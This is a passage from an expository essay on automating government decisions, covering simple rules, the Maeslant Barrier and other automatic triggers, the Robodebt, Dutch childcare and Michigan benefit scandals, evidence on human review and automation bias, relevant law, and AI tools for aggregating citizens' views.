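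An automatic rule binds a government only if ministers cannot easily override it. If a minister could reset an automated system just before an election, people would have little reason to trust the government's promises. Yet citizens need to be able to change a bad rule. Kydland and Prescott suggest a compromise in which Congress sets the rules by law and any change takes effect only after two years, except perhaps in emergencies. They also think a democracy should probably prefer simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one.

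### Simple rules when data are few

Simplicity can also improve accuracy. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) applied this idea to banks, drawing on the work of the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A complex model has many quantities to estimate, and if there are few data, its estimates will reflect chance variation as well as real patterns. A simple rule leaves out some real patterns but produces fewer errors of this kind. For example, an investor can divide money equally between the available assets or calculate an ideal mix from past returns. One study found that the calculation would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than equal shares.

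Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is money from the owners that can absorb losses. International rules had come to rely on risk-weighted ratios, which count risky assets more heavily than safe ones and often use the banks' own models to decide which are risky. The simpler leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. Haldane and Madouros compared the two measures in about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Risk-weighted ratios before the crisis did not differ significantly between these 37 banks and the rest. Leverage ratios were significantly lower in the 37 banks, by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

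Among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, however, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the risks of small banks may be easier to estimate. But American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to choose riskier assets, since the ratio treats all assets alike. If so, using the leverage ratio as a rule made it less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts.

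The amount of data also mattered. When Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with several indicators to 100 of these American banks, it predicted failures among other banks less well than assuming every bank had the same risk. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it predicted better than that assumption, but still worse than a model based only on how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues claim only that simple methods can sometimes do better than complex ones, especially when data are limited or extreme events are common. Bank Underground's *The Dog and the Boomerang* (2017) replies that complex rules sometimes catch risks that simple ones miss, and that a simple rule can be less prudent.

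The case for simple rules is therefore also a case against complex AI systems trained on few examples, but it is not a case for removing people. According to *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), the Bank of England's summary of the speech, Haldane wanted a shorter rulebook and experienced supervisors who would rely more on their own judgement.

### Automatic decisions in practice

Governments and companies also automate decisions because people would be too slow or unreliable. The Maeslant Barrier near Rotterdam has two gates, each 210 metres wide, that keep storm surges out of the city. They close automatically when a computer forecasts a water level more than 3 metres above the usual reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier. The table compares the barrier with three other automatic mechanisms.

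| Mechanism | Who sets the rule | Trigger | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maeslant Barrier | The Dutch water authorities, within legal limits on failure | A forecast of high water | A team on duty during storms |
| Japanese bullet trains | The railway companies | Strong shaking at a seismometer, or an earthquake warning | Nobody in the first seconds; controllers decide when to restart |
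| American trading halts | Stock exchanges, with the approval of the federal regulator | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in a leading share index within a day | The regulator, by emergency order |
| American extended unemployment benefits | Congress, with some options for the states | High unemployment in a state that is also well above earlier years | Congress, and states within their options |

CGI, which built the barrier's decision system, reports that the Dutch ministry considered a computer safer because people fail once in every 1,000 decisions. CGI has an interest in this claim, and the figure needs to be compared with the computer's own failure rate. The law allows the barrier to fail in at most 1 of every 100 closings, according to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a review by the Dutch government's advisers on IT projects. If CGI's figure is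 right, human decisions would account for about a tenth of the failures the law allows. But people also make the automatic system safer. A contract notice in the EU's procurement journal, TED (2023), states that the team on duty makes an important contribution to meeting the legal limit. When a delayed upgrade to part of the control system raised the risk of failure, the barrier's managers added people to the team.

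For 26 years the barrier closed only in tests or after its operators intervened, according to Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*. Rijkswaterstaat lowered the threshold to 2.6 metres during storm Eleanor in 2018, for example, as Dutch Water Sector reported. The barrier first closed automatically at the normal threshold during storm Pia in December 2023, according to *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024). Forecasts had varied widely in the days before. On the morning of the storm, the official forecast for Rotterdam with the barrier open was exactly 3 metres. With the barrier closed, the water there reached only 2.44 metres. This single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a barrier that failed one time in ten would still have had a 90% chance of closing.

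Earthquakes leave much less time. Japanese railways have seismometers that detect the first waves of an earthquake and cut the power to bullet trains, which makes them brake. In the great earthquake of March 2011, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed, although a test train did. The system helps less when the earthquake is close, because strong shaking arrives almost as soon as the warning. Bullet trains derailed in such earthquakes in 2004 and 2022. In 2013 a false warning of a major earthquake stopped trains. A needless stop does little harm compared with a derailment at full speed, so it makes sense to stop trains even when the danger is uncertain.

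The United States introduced trading halts after the stock market crash of 1987 to give investors time to think. In March 2020, 7% falls triggered 15-minute halts on four days, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market early after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour. Investors had probably rushed to sell before the rule could stop them. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

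Extended unemployment benefits avoid the delay that worried Friedman, because they can begin without Congress first noticing a recession and passing a new law. Under a 1970 law, people in states with high and rising unemployment can receive benefits for additional weeks. But because the trigger compares unemployment with earlier years, the benefits can end during a long slump while jobs are still scarce. From 2010, Congress let states use an additional earlier year in the comparison, but by autumn 2012 almost none still qualified, even with national unemployment close to 8%. Congress has also repeatedly added temporary programmes in recessions.

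### Who made the choice

The bullet trains are a counterexample to the fourth premise of the argument from uncertainty, which is that full automation takes the choice of which errors to risk away from accountable people and public debate. No one judges whether to stop the trains, but people decided beforehand to accept many needless stops to avoid a few derailments. The premise is therefore too strong if it covers every fully automated decision. When a legislature has fixed the relevant values by law, it can leave a computer to apply them and still be responsible for the result.

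This defence depends on a public decision to adopt the rule, a practical way to repeal it, and a narrow scope. Extended benefits meet these conditions well, since elected representatives voted for them and can change them. The barrier's computer can close a waterway but does not determine which towns deserve protection. Anyone can look up the 3-metre threshold and ask parliament to change it. A lower threshold would protect more low-lying land but block ships more often, so residents and the port may reasonably disagree. The trains meet the first condition less well, because companies chose the limits and few passengers know them.

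### Old rules and learned rules

A rule can satisfy all these conditions when a legislature adopts it and still fail in a situation that nobody foresaw. In 2019 the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send people money automatically whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That signal had accompanied every American recession since 1970. It appeared again in the summer of 2024, but the economy kept growing. Sahm doubted that a recession had begun, because part of the rise came from more people looking for work. If Congress had adopted her plan, the government would have sent the money anyway, and an official who shared her doubts could have stopped the payments only if the law allowed it.

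Other rules slowly stop serving their original purpose. Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, generally excludes single people with more than $2,000 in savings and other countable assets. The limit has not changed since 1989, while prices have more than doubled, so the rule has become much stricter without a vote. The Maeslant Barrier may face a similar problem. Sewberath-Misser (2022) notes that climate models predict a larger rise in sea level than the barrier's designers expected. If the threshold stays at 3 metres, the barrier will close more often and disrupt the port more. A law can reduce this problem by adjusting money limits for inflation or by expiring unless parliament renews it.

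The defence of automatic rules is weakest for learned systems, because there may be no rule that anyone can state. Suppose Rijkswaterstaat replaced the 3-metre threshold with a neural network trained on past storms to decide when to close the barrier. Engineers could run it through thousands of simulated storms and estimate the water level at which it would close the barrier. But residents could not look up the threshold or campaign for a different one, and the network might behave differently in a storm unlike any in the tests.

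Written software can also be hard to understand. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) examines the part of the barrier's software that controls its pumps, valves and doors. The design document for this part contains about 15,000 lines of code, and nobody had formally checked it. The researchers found that when some pumps failed, the design could switch on more pumps than the power supply allowed. Their exact model is secret for national security reasons. The Dutch IT advisers found similar gaps between the design, the software and the tests in other parts of the system, although they traced none of about 2,100 incidents over twelve years to the software they reviewed. The public can still debate the threshold without understanding this code, because the threshold is written down separately.

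An agency could keep that advantage by letting a learned system forecast the water level and leaving the threshold in a public rule. Forecast errors could still change the rule in practice. If the system forecast extreme surges 20 centimetres too low, the barrier would close only when the true level was heading above 3.2 metres. Officials would need to check the forecasts for such errors, particularly in rare storms, for which they would have the least data.

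### Suspending rules in an emergency

Governments have often suspended fixed rules in emergencies. An 1844 law limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. In the financial panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government told the Bank that it could exceed the limit and promised to protect it from the legal consequences. The Bank needed to exceed it only in 1857. In the other two panics, the news that it could lend more was enough to calm people.

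The pandemic exposed a weakness in the leverage ratio, which Haldane had praised for its simplicity. In the spring of 2020, American banks took in large deposits while the market for government bonds was under strain. Because the ratio treats safe and risky assets alike, it discouraged banks from holding more cash and government bonds when the economy needed them to. The Federal Reserve let the largest banks exclude these assets from the calculation for a year, then ended the exemption on schedule.

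Germany's constitution limits government borrowing but allows parliament to suspend the limit in an emergency beyond the state's control. Parliament did so during the pandemic. The government later moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority into a climate fund. In November 2023 the constitutional court struck this down, partly because the government had not shown how the spending was connected to the emergency.

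Legislators could make suspension automatic too, for example by lifting a borrowing limit whenever national income fell by 5%. This would work for emergencies they can describe in advance, but somebody would still have to recognise the others. Giving people the power to suspend a rule weakens the commitment that Kydland and Prescott wanted. Banks that expect a government to relax its rules in a crisis may take more risks beforehand, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect a dam. A government can limit this effect by naming in advance who may suspend a rule and for how long, and by letting a court review the decision, as Germany does.

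## What human review of automated decisions achieves

Welfare scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan give limited support to the common hope that officials who check automated decisions will notice a failing rule in time to suspend it. Staff took part in all three, and they often followed the same faulty rules as the computers.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the incomes people had declared with tax office figures for what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefit that the averaged income would have ruled out.

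Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13, when they rightly claim benefit. They have earned $26,000 in the year, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. If benefit falls by half of any income above $200, the system calculates an overpayment of

(1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = $400

in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or $5,200 in total. The true debt is zero.

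An annual total does not show when a person earned the money. If the same person had earned $2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and nothing in the others, the overpayment would have been $900 a fortnight, or $11,700, assuming the benefit was at least that large. The total of $26,000 is consistent with a debt of zero, $11,700 or many amounts in between. The department picked one of these amounts and treated it as known. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the royal commission that later investigated it, wrote in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings. Steady earnings were especially unlikely for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

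Payslips or an employer's records would have removed this uncertainty. Before Robodebt, according to Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the commission's own overview, staff selected about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, required employers to supply details. Under Robodebt the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It expected recipients to disprove its figures, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep them for six months. A Senate committee's chapter, Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, describes this as outsourcing the checks to the recipients.

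The department also left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to get people to respond online. In its trials, only about 40% of people had made contact, so it could expect to average the earnings of most of the rest. By late January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the department's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required actual fortnightly income. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove that the money was owed. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging in all the others, and it could do so more easily because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The government stopped relying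 on averaging alone in November 2019, after two court challenges. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The fault therefore lay in law and design. Better forecasting would not have corrected it, and adding a person at the end of the process would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures if the recipient did not respond. An officer following that procedure would also have demanded $5,200 in the example above.

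### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In a comment article against the UAE's plan, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system in the Netherlands wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a more limited system. Software calculated benefits and approved most applications without human involvement. Each month, a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications gave every application a risk score, and staff received the 100 with the highest scores. An official then checked the details, often asked the family for documents, and could hold back payment in the meantime.

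Officials therefore read only the files of families under suspicion, but they could not see which of several dozen indicators had produced a high score. Until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory. An official who knows only that a case has a high risk score cannot discount a bad reason for it.

People who chose cases without the model may have been more biased than the model. A separate anti-fraud team investigated suspected organised fraud, often involving childcare agencies, and in two investigations the benefits office requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, reports that in 2014 the odds of selection by the risk model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others, while for the anti-fraud team the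 ratio was 16.10. The team looked at different cases and the ratios do not show why it chose them, so this is not a fair comparison of people and software, but it is evidence against assuming that human selection is safer.

Repayment demands made after selection caused most of the financial harm. Parents had to repay every euro they had received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that flawed laws had erased the difference between fraud and error, and that the administrative courts knew of the devastating results but failed to protect people. When officials were uncertain whether an application was correct, they could usually reduce that uncertainty by asking for documents. The size of the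 repayment depended on the law and on how officials and judges applied it.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan used software to look for unemployment benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In many cases the software both made the finding and imposed the penalty. In others it started the case and an investigator took over. The state later re-examined 62,784 cases that people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

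| Who handled the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early, partial check had found an error rate of 93%. The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't prove it, because the cases they received may have differed from the start.

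Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a mistake much like Robodebt's even when investigators were involved. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the first 14,454 re-examined cases that both staff and the automated system had handled. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and in 72% of the reversals the original finding had come from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, though they could have made that contact before the accusation.

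Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records can show that someone was overpaid, but they give little evidence of intent. Intent is harder to establish than income, and some uncertainty about it may remain even after an interview. The agency wrongly treated a discrepancy as proof of intent. In August 2015, it stopped issuing fraud findings made by computer alone.

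### How review can add mistakes

A reviewer who corrects some wrong decisions will also change some right ones. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones. If the system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 25 and adds 19, so 44 remain. If a better system makes only 10, the same reviewer corrects 5 and adds about 20, so about 25 remain. With this reviewer, checking every case adds more mistakes than it removes once the system's error rate falls below about 4%.

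A count of mistakes treats them all equally, but a government might accept several wrong payments to prevent one family from wrongly losing its home. The government could also let reviewers cancel penalties but not add them.

### Evidence on deference

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to point out events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them. Students who had the same instruments but no aid responded correctly to 97% of those events.

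More accurate systems may make people less attentive. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found in an experiment with 181 recruiters that those helped by a better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those who knew their AI was weaker. Extra work can also discourage people from disagreeing with a system. In a 2025 experiment with about 2,800 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct each error they reported. A caseworker who can approve a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it has the same incentive to approve.

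Training does not seem to stop wrong advice from misleading people. In a small randomised trial published as a preprint in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six invented patients. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI and could ignore the advice. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those whose advice did not contain those errors.

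People don't always defer more to machines than to other people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Officials might therefore still defer if their agency replaced its algorithm with an expert's report.

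Some officials also defer because disagreement is uncomfortable or risky. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that many people recognised Robodebt's flaws but did not challenge its results, and suggests that a general dislike of uncertainty was one reason. A debt of exactly $5,200 looks more certain than a range from zero to $11,700. But the department also defended the scheme against lawyers and tribunals, so a junior officer with doubts would have had to be willing to oppose the department as well as tolerate uncertainty.

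### When overrides help

The best evidence for human review comes from child welfare. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate with the help of a computer-generated risk score. A software fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues showed in 2020 that staff departed from the score more often when it was wrong, although they could not see the correct one. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit.

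*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which caseworkers caught and overrode mistaken outputs. The researchers also tested language models on case notes from a Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help staff track whether a family was meeting its agreed goals, but they failed to identify cases whose course depended on a social worker's discretionary judgement, which is where staff most wanted help. The researchers mainly used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model they could run without sending private files elsewhere. Stronger models may do better.

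In a 2023 study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most of these overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Some reviewers can therefore be useful even when overrides make decisions worse on average, and an agency that records the results of overrides could give more freedom to officials who use it well.

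In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) compared cases in which a judge did or did not see a risk assessment before deciding whether to demand cash bail. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following its recommendations automatically would have produced worse results than leaving the decision to the judge. The tool was a scoring system much simpler than the algorithm in the New York bail study. Together, the two studies suggest that a government has to test its own system with its own officials, because neither algorithms nor officials make better decisions in every setting.

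In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could make matters worse, because an agency can justify a flawed system by promising that someone will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the task and give evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's plan and reject it.

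His criticism is persuasive where reviewers see only a score and have a few minutes to accept it, but weaker where they have independent information, as the hotline staff did. In the Michigan cases that the agency reversed because of new information, contacting the claimant was the useful step.

### More claims and less time

AI also makes it easier to write claims, appeals and objections. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to draft objections to planning applications. Australia's Fair Work Commission handles disputes between workers and employers, and its president, Adam Hatcher, has partly attributed a sharp rise in cases to AI. In one 2025 case, a man used ChatGPT to prepare a claim that was more than two years late, and the commission dismissed it.

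Some additional claims are valid and come from people who previously could not have written them or paid a lawyer. Agencies seldom know which claims AI helped to write, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its consequence for review is easier to calculate. For example, an office with ten reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on cases has 4,200 minutes of review time a day. If 210 cases arrive each day, each gets 20 minutes. If the number of cases doubles and AI makes each file twice as long, each case gets 10 minutes, or a quarter of the earlier time per page.

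The office could hire more staff, or it could use AI to summarise the files. A summary saves time, but the reviewer may then rely on AI for both the recommendation and the facts needed to check it. It would be safer to send simple approvals through automatically and keep the reviewers' time for refusals. The office would still have to check a random sample of approvals to estimate how many were wrong.

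AI agents make it even harder for officials to check everything. In *Governing with agentic AI*, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) thinks agents could be valuable to governments, but warns that the technology is advancing faster than the arrangements to govern it. The group's members come from several governments and write in their own names, not for the OECD. If an agent takes 50 steps to process a permit, an official who sees only the last step may not notice that the agent misread a document in the third. The official's control then depends heavily on which actions the agent may take without permission and on whether someone can stop it.

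### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises, provided the law protects the people affected. A state can therefore automate many decisions if its parliament passes such a law.

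Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves open how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person act on the score.

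How far Article 22 applies to government is disputed. In 2024 the Dutch government asked its data protection authority whether the article covers tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checks (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024). The government later described such tools to parliament as support for finding files that need attention (Tweede Kamer, 2025). That description may not settle the question, because in the childcare affair selection alone could delay a family's money. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, which would mainly clarify when companies may automate decisions about contracts.

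Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore does not yet bind an agency's benefit system.

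Germany's federal law on administrative procedure allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for its own assessment. Tax and social security have separate, looser rules. The general rule leaves the weighing of competing considerations to people, but it would not necessarily have prevented Robodebt, because dividing a year's earnings by 26, as that scheme did, involves no discretion. Australian law also requires an official who has discretion to exercise it personally, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*.

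The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows organisations to automate significant decisions in most circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. People have a right to learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The main change is that a human reviewer often becomes involved only after the decision, and only if someone asks.

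### Control over the rule

A right to ask for review helps only those who use it. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, while people did not appeal in another 62,784. The state later reversed about 70% of the unappealed findings, so many people with a good case never brought it. Under Robodebt, even people who won did not change the rule for anyone else.

Suppose an agency sends 10,000 debt notices a month and a single faulty rule makes 2,000 of them wrong. The table shows what different controls would achieve in a year.

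| Control | Wrong notices sent | Wrong notices still in force after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Officials check every notice first and catch half of the errors | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| One in ten of those affected appeals and wins, and the agency corrects only those cases | 24,000 | 21,600 |
| The same appeals lead the agency to suspend the rule after three months and reopen past cases | 6,000 | 0 |

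Appeals and the power to suspend an automated system work best together, since appeals reveal faults and suspension stops them from affecting more cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules behind their automated systems so that independent experts can examine them, and that a public body be able to audit those systems. It also recommended that the tribunal publish its important rulings and that senior officials receive them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission as calling Robodebt's software "extremely rigid", because it would keep applying its rules until people changed them. This rigidity also means that a single correction applies to every later case.

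Oversight of the rule itself can also fail. In 2017 Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt's rules and concluded that they accurately reflected the law. Senior officials at the Department of Social Services had given him an untrue explanation of the department's earlier legal advice. The royal commission later recommended that departments be legally required to help with the ombudsman's investigations. Nearly three years after the commission reported, an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) still called for properly resourced independent oversight.

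Suspending a rule does little about mistakes that have no common cause. If 2,000 families each lose a benefit because of a different missing fact, an auditor will find no pattern, and somebody has to talk to the families. An agency can concentrate these conversations on decisions that would cause serious harm before an appeal could succeed, such as ending a family's housing support.

An agency can also delay the harm from a wrong decision instead of reviewing every case in advance. The royal commission recommended that the welfare agency generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court went further and required the state to offer people who rely on welfare to live a hearing before it cuts off their payments. Under such a rule, a computer can flag a case, but the payments continue until a person has heard the claimant's side.

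## Whether capable AI could settle the value judgements too

A right to a hearing assumes that a person should weigh a claimant's hardship against the cost to the public. The most ambitious critics of the argument from uncertainty reject that assumption. They accept that someone must choose which errors to risk, but think that capable AI, meaning AI at least as good as skilled analysts, could make that choice as well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

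1. Which errors a government should risk depends mainly on what its citizens want.
2. What citizens want is a fact about them, and a system can learn it from what they say and do.
3. A system could take account of millions of people's wishes, while a parliament hears from only a few.
4. A government could therefore automate the value judgements as well as the forecasts.

### Sætra's defence and public opinion

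In 2020 the Norwegian political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra published what he called a "shallow defence" of government by AI. He imagined a system much better than people at forming policy. He considered objections including that citizens must take part in politics for a government to be legitimate, that machines are not moral beings, and that government must be transparent and accountable. He concluded that none of them defeats the idea if people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals, and there are mechanisms for control and a backup.

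Sætra therefore leaves the most basic values to people. But many value judgements arise at a lower level. A society can agree that it wants to protect its coast and still disagree about whether to build the sea wall that does best in the worst case or the one with the lowest average cost.

Public opinion on government by AI depends on how researchers ask about it. In 2021 IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries, and 51% of the Europeans favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Some of them may just have wanted fewer politicians. In an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 572 people judged different ways of making decisions in the European Union. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated a mixture of AI and elected institutions about as highly as the present system for its procedures and results, but thought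 the present system gave citizens more of a say. Both studies are several years old, and public acceptance would not show that AI decides well.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to have AI find out what a group wants is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system on more than 5,000 people in Britain. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

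Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to find the most acceptable drafts. The members then rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

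In 75 groups, the researchers gave one randomly chosen member some training and promised a bonus for writing a better statement than the system. The other members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The system's statements were also longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

The members' views also moved closer together. Within a group, the majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Views seemed to converge similarly when members preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation itself may matter more than the use of AI.

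On average, 29% of a group's members held the minority view. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The researchers present the higher figure as protection against a tyranny of the majority, but a member of the majority could reasonably object to it, and the data cannot show which weight is fair.

The groups had at most five members, nobody checked their facts, and no law depended on the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system is not meant to produce binding policies on its own. They also warn that people might misstate their opinions to influence the outcome, which would be more tempting if the outcome were a law.

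### Generative social choice

A statement that everyone accepts may leave out the points people disagree on most. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a language model to write a short list of statements that represents different opinions in proportion to their support. The model predicts how well any statement would express each person's view, and writes new statements for groups of people who think alike.

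The list provably has a property called balanced justified representation, which means that a large group with a common view always gets some representation. Suppose 100 people share a list of five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. If at least 20 people would all rate the same possible statement 6 out of 7 or higher, the method must assign at least one of them a statement that they rate 6 or higher.

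The proof assumes that the model's predictions and statements are perfect. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show that a similar guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Their method also outperformed four simpler ones on four sets of opinions about medicines and city improvements.

Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy. They used the opinions of 100 Americans to produce five statements, then assigned one to each member of a new sample of 100. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Such a list can summarize a divided public well, but its statements can contradict each other. A legislature that received it would know more about what people think but would still have to decide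 what the law should be.

### Simulated citizens

Other researchers try to predict people's answers without asking them each new question. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and played games for real money. In a later version of the study, the researchers removed the test questions from this information, gave the rest to Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to answer as each person would.

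| Method of predicting answers to 150 survey questions | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation thus closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer and people's own consistency. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the simulations' accuracy as a share of people's own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right. On the same measure, the best simulation in the table scores 92%, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75%.

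The simulations also overstated how closely people's attitudes follow their general political ideology. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the real participants and 0.38 in the best simulations, so a government that relied on them would underestimate how many people hold views from both sides. In the games, which tested what people did with money, the simulations were no more accurate than predicting the average for everyone.

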